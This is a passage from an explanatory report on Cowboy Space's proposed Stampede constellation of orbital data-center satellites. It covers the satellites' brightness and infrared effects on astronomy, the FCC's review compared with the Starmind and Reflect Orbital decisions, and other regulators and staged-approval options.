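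F/F☉ = (r/π) · A · cos θ / d²

where r is the fraction of sunlight that the wing scatters, A its area, θ the angle from which the observer sees it and d the distance. For the June example, 5,000 square meters of dark solar cells that scatter 1 to 5 percent of the light would shine at magnitude 1.3 to −0.4. (Astronomers' magnitudes run backward: lower numbers are brighter, and the naked eye can see down to about 6.) This is in the range of the brightest stars. At other times the wings could be much fainter, because observers would see them edge-on or from behind. BlueWalker 3, a test satellite with an antenna of only 64 square meters, reached magnitude 0.4, so the estimate is not extravagant.

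Astronomers have asked operators to keep their satellites fainter than magnitude 7. In the June example, a Stampede satellite would have to be 200 to 900 times fainter to meet that target. The American Astronomical Society (2026), responding to SpaceX in March, told the FCC that even magnitude 7 is not a safe threshold for constellations this large.

The satellites would also glow in the infrared. Seen from 850 kilometers away, a satellite shedding 1.25 megawatts of heat would be thousands of times brighter than the star Vega at wavelengths around 10 micrometers. Few ground-based telescopes observe at these wavelengths, and those that do cover only a tiny patch of sky at a time, so satellites should rarely cross their view. But no paint can hide the glow, because radiators shed heat by emitting infrared light.

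Satellites also interfere with space telescopes that orbit below them. Alejandro Borlaff and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in December 2025 that 560,000 satellites would leave streaks in about 40 percent of the Hubble telescope's images and 96 percent of those from SPHEREx, a NASA infrared telescope. SPHEREx flies in a dawn-dusk orbit at about 650 kilometers, just below the altitude range Cowboy Space wants. Stampede would have less than 4 percent as many satellites as the study assumed, but they would be far larger than most of those in the study.

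A European Southern Observatory study examines the plans of SpaceX and Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to light the ground with mirrors in space. Olivier Hainaut, who led the study, told Common Dreams that a satellite crossing the field of view leaves a bright streak, "zapping whatever is behind it." According to Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn*, the observatory, the Royal Astronomical Society and the International Astronomical Union have opposed those two plans at the FCC.

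The American Astronomical Society has also filed comments on Starcloud's 88,000 satellites (*AAS Comments on Starcloud FCC Application to Operate 88,000 Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). When the FCC approved Starmind, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). It wants the FCC to consider optical and infrared astronomy in such cases because no other licensing agency does. Its reasoning also applies to Stampede, particularly for infrared astronomy.

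Cowboy Space promises to make its satellites less reflective and to work with astronomers, but it has not committed to a maximum brightness. It has fewer ways to dim its satellites than operators of internet constellations do. Starlink satellites can tilt their solar panels to hide them from observers for part of an orbit, but Stampede's computers need nearly all the power their panels can collect. Darker radiators would absorb more sunlight and cool less well. The company could still choose solar cells and coatings that scatter little light, and tell observatories exactly where each satellite will be. Astronomers measured the brightness of BlueWalker 3 within days of its antenna unfolding, and they could test the company's promise on the first Stampede satellite just as quickly.

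## How the FCC has handled this application and similar ones

By early December 2026, the FCC had been reviewing Stampede for almost six months and had not published a decision. Meanwhile, it licensed SpaceX's Starmind and a single satellite with a mirror for lighting the ground at night, both of which drew many of the same objections as Stampede. In the mirror satellite's case, the agency explained at length which objections it will not consider.

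### The case since June

The FCC began its review on June 12, when it accepted the application for filing. In its notice, the FCC said it could still return the application if it broke the rules. It also warned that a decision might depend on applications earlier in the queue. SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin had all applied before Cowboy Space.

Yaffe reported that six days later he and two outside lawyers made the company's case to Commissioner Olivia Trusty and her staff and, separately, to two of Commissioner Anna Gomez's advisers. He listed no meeting with the office of Brendan Carr, the chairman and only other commissioner. The three commissioners may never vote on Stampede, though. The FCC's Space Bureau decided the mirror case under authority the commissioners have delegated to it, and in January it approved a large expansion of Starlink the same way.

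Critics had 30 days to comment. The Secure World Foundation (2026) called plans like Stampede "a qualitative shift in the scale of proposed constellation operations" when it published its July 10 filing. Cowboy Space then filed its consolidated opposition, and CSE replied. In the Starmind case, SpaceX filed its consolidated opposition ten days after the comment deadline. The *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER, 2026) followed a week later. On that timetable, the formal exchange about Stampede would have ended around the end of July.

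| | Filed | Accepted | Decided | Time from acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect Orbital (one mirror satellite) | July 29, 2025 | February 6, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 153 days |
| Starmind | January 30, 2026 | February 4, 2026 | November 25, 2026 | 294 days |
| Stampede | May 11, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | No decision by December 5, 2026 | 176 days so far |

If the FCC took as long with Stampede as it did with Starmind, it would decide in early April 2027, about twenty months before Big Iron's planned first flight. Both sides can keep arguing until then. CSE's *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026) is dated September 22, two months before the FCC approved Starmind.

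### The question about size

The FCC's letter asking for the satellites' dimensions is dated August 28, according to Nexithon Technologies. SatNews reported it on September 11. In June, Yaffe had told officials that the solar wings would be 60 meters long, but his slides gave no width, so the request was reasonable. Two wings of that length would have a total area of 1,200 square meters if they were 10 meters wide and 8,760 if 73 meters wide.

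That sevenfold difference affects most of the debris review, because a satellite's area determines how often debris hits it and how fast drag brings it down after a failure. Applicants usually calculate these risks with NASA's debris assessment software, which needs the satellite's area and mass. The exception is the collision risk of a working satellite, which operators may count as zero.

The press does not appear to have reported a formal answer from Cowboy Space. The company did give a public one in a presentation on October 26, when it showed a satellite measuring 132 by 73 meters. The FCC normally requires a licensee to build what it described in its application, so including dimensions in the official record would commit the company to them, which the presentation does not.

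### Starmind, approved in part

The FCC authorized Starmind on November 25. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) describes it as the first US authorization for a network designed to process data in orbit, so Starcloud, Blue Origin and Orbital had no such license on that date. Starcloud's application had been open for comment since at least April 13, when the American Astronomical Society filed its objections. The Secure World Foundation had commented on Blue Origin's application by July. Neither Starcloud nor Blue Origin appears to have received a decision by early December.

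EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC granted SpaceX's application in part and deferred the rest. Carr called the approval "a historic first," but the agency still has to approve SpaceX's debris plan for orbits above 600 kilometers. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that the license restricts the use of some spectrum and includes safeguards against interference.

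SpaceX also has to meet a first deadline of November 25, 2033, exactly seven years after the decision, according to GeekRadar. Inquisitr reports that all one million satellites are due by 2040. These deadlines seem to follow the International Telecommunication Union's schedule, which gives an operator seven years to start using its frequencies and another seven to complete the constellation. A tenth of the satellites are due after nine years and half after twelve.

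Cowboy Space asked the FCC not to set any deadlines. If the FCC gave it the same schedule in early 2027, the company would need one satellite in orbit by 2034, 2,000 by 2036, 10,000 by 2039 and 20,000 by 2041. It could meet the first deadline even if Big Iron flew almost five years late. The second would be far harder, because keeping 2,000 satellites in orbit takes 400 launches a year, more than the world attempted in 2025. But the union's penalty for missing this nine-year deadline is mild. An operator may still plan for ten times the number of satellites it has launched, so if Cowboy Space had launched 100 by 2036, it would keep the right to 1,000.

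SpaceX's experience with the processing round is more encouraging for Cowboy Space. The FCC licensed Starmind while other applications for overlapping frequencies were pending, although it could have delayed them all and considered them together.

*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports that the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society still have concerns about collisions, the effects of reentries on the atmosphere, and both optical and radio astronomy. The FCC has partly addressed the concern about collisions by postponing its approval of the higher orbits. It had already taken a position on optical astronomy in July.

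### A mirror in orbit and the limits of the FCC's power

On July 9, 2026, the FCC's Space Bureau allowed the startup Reflect Orbital to fly Earendil-1 (*Order and Authorization*, 2026). The satellite will unfold a steerable mirror at an altitude of about 625 kilometers and reflect sunlight onto chosen places at night. The American Astronomical Society had petitioned the FCC to refuse, and more than 1,800 people wrote letters, about two thirds apparently based on templates.

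The bureau started with the Communications Act, which gives the FCC power over radio. Satellites need FCC licenses because they transmit radio signals. The agency also reviews debris, reasoning that it endangers communications satellites. Light from a mirror neither interferes with radio nor creates debris, so the bureau concluded that it could not refuse the license or add conditions to protect optical astronomy. It cited the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so an agency is now more likely to lose in court if it claims powers that a law doesn't clearly give it.

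The International Astronomical Union had asked the FCC to keep the beam at least 160 kilometers from observatories. The bureau declined, but it required Reflect Orbital to keep promises the company had made, including one to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation. A license for Stampede would presumably require Cowboy Space to keep its promises too, but its promise to make the satellites less reflective would be hard to enforce because it includes no numerical target.

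Carr (2026) described the same limits in letters to Brian Babin and Zoe Lofgren, the leaders of the House science committee. Under the new Part 100 rules, he wrote, the FCC bases its review on its powers over interference, efficient use of spectrum, foreign ownership and orbital debris, and has no general power to weigh everything a satellite does.

### What carries over to Stampede

The Reflect Orbital decision covers one small satellite, licensed for two years, and the bureau stressed that it would judge any larger system separately. Some of the bureau's answers would also apply to 20,000 satellites, but others depended on there being only one.

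| Objection | FCC's answer in the Reflect Orbital case | How it would apply to Stampede |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to optical astronomy | Outside its review | Applies unchanged |
| Combined collision risk of a constellation | The rules set limits only for single satellites, and a constellation was hypothetical | The first reason applies, but Stampede is an application for a constellation |
| The technology or the business may fail | Not for the bureau to decide | Applies unchanged |
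| Pieces could hit people | Calculated risk of 1 in 119,400, within the limit of 1 in 10,000 | On rough assumptions, 6 in 10,000 unless the company aims each satellite at the ocean |
| No environmental review | Licensing a radio station is exempt, and one satellite would not justify a review anyway | The first reason applies; the second is much weaker for 4,000 reentries a year |

The second row shows why the Secure World Foundation's calculation for the whole system, though correct, may have little effect. The FCC still hasn't adopted a rule on combined collision risk, so an applicant can meet every limit with a constellation that is expected to have twenty collisions. The bureau also wrote that new duties for a whole class of satellites should normally come from a general rulemaking, in which everyone affected can take part.

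Cowboy Space's missing debris figures are a bigger obstacle to a license than doubts about its radiators or finances. More than twenty years ago, the FCC stopped asking applicants to prove they can pay for their satellites, but its review does cover debris. Reflect Orbital supplied a detailed description of its propulsion, calculations of its collision risk and evidence that its satellite would fall out of orbit within a year even without maneuvers. Cowboy Space has not finished the design that such calculations depend on. It also cannot rely on drag as Reflect Orbital does, so its disposal plan depends on its satellites' engines.

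SpaceX's record in orbit also helped it win approval. In January 2026, the FCC (2026) allowed it to launch 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and put off a decision on the rest. The agency based this on the "real-world performance" of the satellites already in orbit, according to isstracker.pl's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*, even though the upgraded version had not yet flown. Cowboy Space cannot draw on thousands of similar satellites as SpaceX did, because it has flown only one small satellite with a power-beaming laser.

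Stampede would also have one-fiftieth as many satellites as Starmind, which ought to make it easier to approve, but its altitude offsets much of that advantage. The FCC could let SpaceX launch some satellites right away because two of Starmind's six shells lie below 600 kilometers, whereas all of Stampede's orbits are above 700. If the agency treated those orbits as it treated SpaceX's higher shells, Cowboy Space would have a license but could not launch any Stampede satellites until the FCC approved a debris plan.

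That is probably the most likely outcome. The FCC has shown that it wants to approve such systems and has ruled out many of the usual grounds for refusal. Postponing the debris review would let it approve this one before the design is finished. The FCC could also request more information or go a long time without responding while the question about size remains open.

### Who else has to agree

Cowboy Space needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch Big Iron. The FAA reviews the danger to people on the ground and in aircraft, and the environmental effects of launches. It forecasts that US commercial launches and reentries together could reach 507 a year by 2036, a figure that CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, quotes in a letter to the agency. Stampede at full size would need about 4,000 launches a year, about eight times that forecast.

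Each Cowboy Space rocket stage would also be the data center, so the FAA and FCC would have to settle where the launch ends and the satellite begins. For a stage that stays in orbit, FAA rules treat the launch as continuing at least until the operator last controls the stage. This normally happens within hours, but Cowboy Space would control each stage for five years. The satellite would probably not need an FAA reentry license, because those are for vehicles designed to return largely intact. The FCC's casualty limit would then be the main American check on falling debris.

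Federal users of the radio band raise their concerns through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the government's frequencies. Its involvement can lead to very specific conditions. For example, Reflect Orbital may use one of its downlink frequencies only 42 percent of the time over a station in Iceland, and it must stop transmitting on one uplink frequency whenever NASA's Orion capsule is above the station's horizon during an Artemis mission. Cowboy Space will probably face similar conditions on its backup radio. These would protect government satellites from radio interference but would not address the risk of collision with a 132-meter object crossing their orbit.

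No American agency limits how bright a satellite may be or how much metal a constellation may release into the upper atmosphere, which are among the largest questions about Stampede. The FAA reviews some payloads for their effects on public safety, property, national security and treaty obligations, but it skips whatever the FCC or the Commerce Department already regulates. Other governments have little say either. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, points out that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones.

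Environmental law could fill part of the gap. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them. On July 8, DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER filed their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), which asks the FCC for a single study covering all the applications. One study makes sense because the reentries would all add metal to the same atmosphere. But the FCC approved Starmind less than five months later, and it has proposed to exempt satellites from the act explicitly. The agency's legal position is fairly strong, since a federal appeals court in 2024 upheld the FCC's refusal to order an environmental review of Starlink. An earlier challenge failed in 2022 because the challengers were not entitled to bring it, so the court did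 not rule on the environmental question.

In the Reflect Orbital order, the bureau noted that the FAA considers the environmental effects of launches. But the FAA has proposed to waive some of the laws that require it to do so for commercial launches and reentries. CCIA applauds the proposal in its letter. *Comments on FAA Proposal to Waive Statutory Requirements* (Secure World Foundation, 2026) supports simpler licensing but argues that the government should keep its ability to understand and manage environmental effects. If the waiver goes through, the environmental review that the FCC points critics to may no longer take place.

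Even the FCC's authority over debris is open to challenge. Carr bases it on the agency's duty to manage spectrum, reasoning that the debris rules protect communications equipment in space. That argument is more convincing for a television satellite than for a data center that communicates by laser and keeps a radio for emergencies, and a court could one day reject it. The Commercial Space Federation (2025), an industry group, wants Congress to make the Commerce Department responsible for authorizing new kinds of activity in space. The department would then handle the questions that no agency is responsible for now. But the federation also wants it to approve every application unless it identifies an explicit violation of US law or a treaty, and no US law limits a satellite's brightness.

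### All at once or in stages

Cowboy Space, much of the space industry and the FCC's leadership favor quick approval. The FCC (2026) presented its July reform as a set of clear criteria for deciding when an application serves the public interest, and all three commissioners voted for it. The Commercial Space Federation would add a deadline after which an application is approved automatically if the FCC hasn't ruled on it. Companies raise money and order equipment years before they launch, and they can do so more cheaply if they know the rules. Granting a license also doesn't by itself put anything into orbit. If American regulators are slow, a company may seek a license in a country with less demanding reviews.

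These are good reasons to answer quickly, but weaker reasons to approve all 20,000 satellites at once. Cowboy Space does not plan to launch a Stampede satellite before late 2028. A license for the first few hundred would cover several years of flights even if Big Iron flew as often as Falcon 9. Automatic approval after a deadline would also reward an applicant for leaving its design unfinished, because officials cannot find a violation in figures they have not received.

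The FCC has already used the Secure World Foundation's alternative, approval in stages, for Starlink. In 2022 it authorized 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation satellites that SpaceX had requested, and it waited three years before authorizing another 7,500. The 2022 license also required SpaceX to stop launching if the time its failed satellites would stay in orbit added up to more than 100 years. SpaceX could not resume until the FCC had reviewed the problem.

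The same 100-year limit would be severe at Stampede's altitude. On the earlier estimates for 850 kilometers, four dead satellites with open wings would together exceed it, and a single stage that never unfolded would exceed it seven times over. Cowboy Space would surely object, but the limit is based on what other operators care about, which is how long a failed spacecraft stays in their way. The company could make the limit easier to meet by starting near 700 kilometers, where a dead satellite with open wings comes down in about five years.

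Fixed stages have a drawback of their own, which is that good evidence takes a long time to collect. Suppose the FCC wanted to be 95 percent sure that at least 99 percent of the satellites can dispose of themselves, the goal it sets for large constellations. If none failed, the number of disposals it would need to see is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

At 100 launches a year, Cowboy Space would need about three years to put up that many satellites, and the last would reach the end of its life five years later. Only 29 disposals are needed to be equally sure of the 90 percent minimum. The FCC could therefore set the lower standard for the first expansion and the higher one for the next, while monitoring collisions, failures and brightness from the first flight. Cowboy Space could also shorten the wait by bringing some early satellites down ahead of schedule, if it were willing to lose their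 remaining computing.
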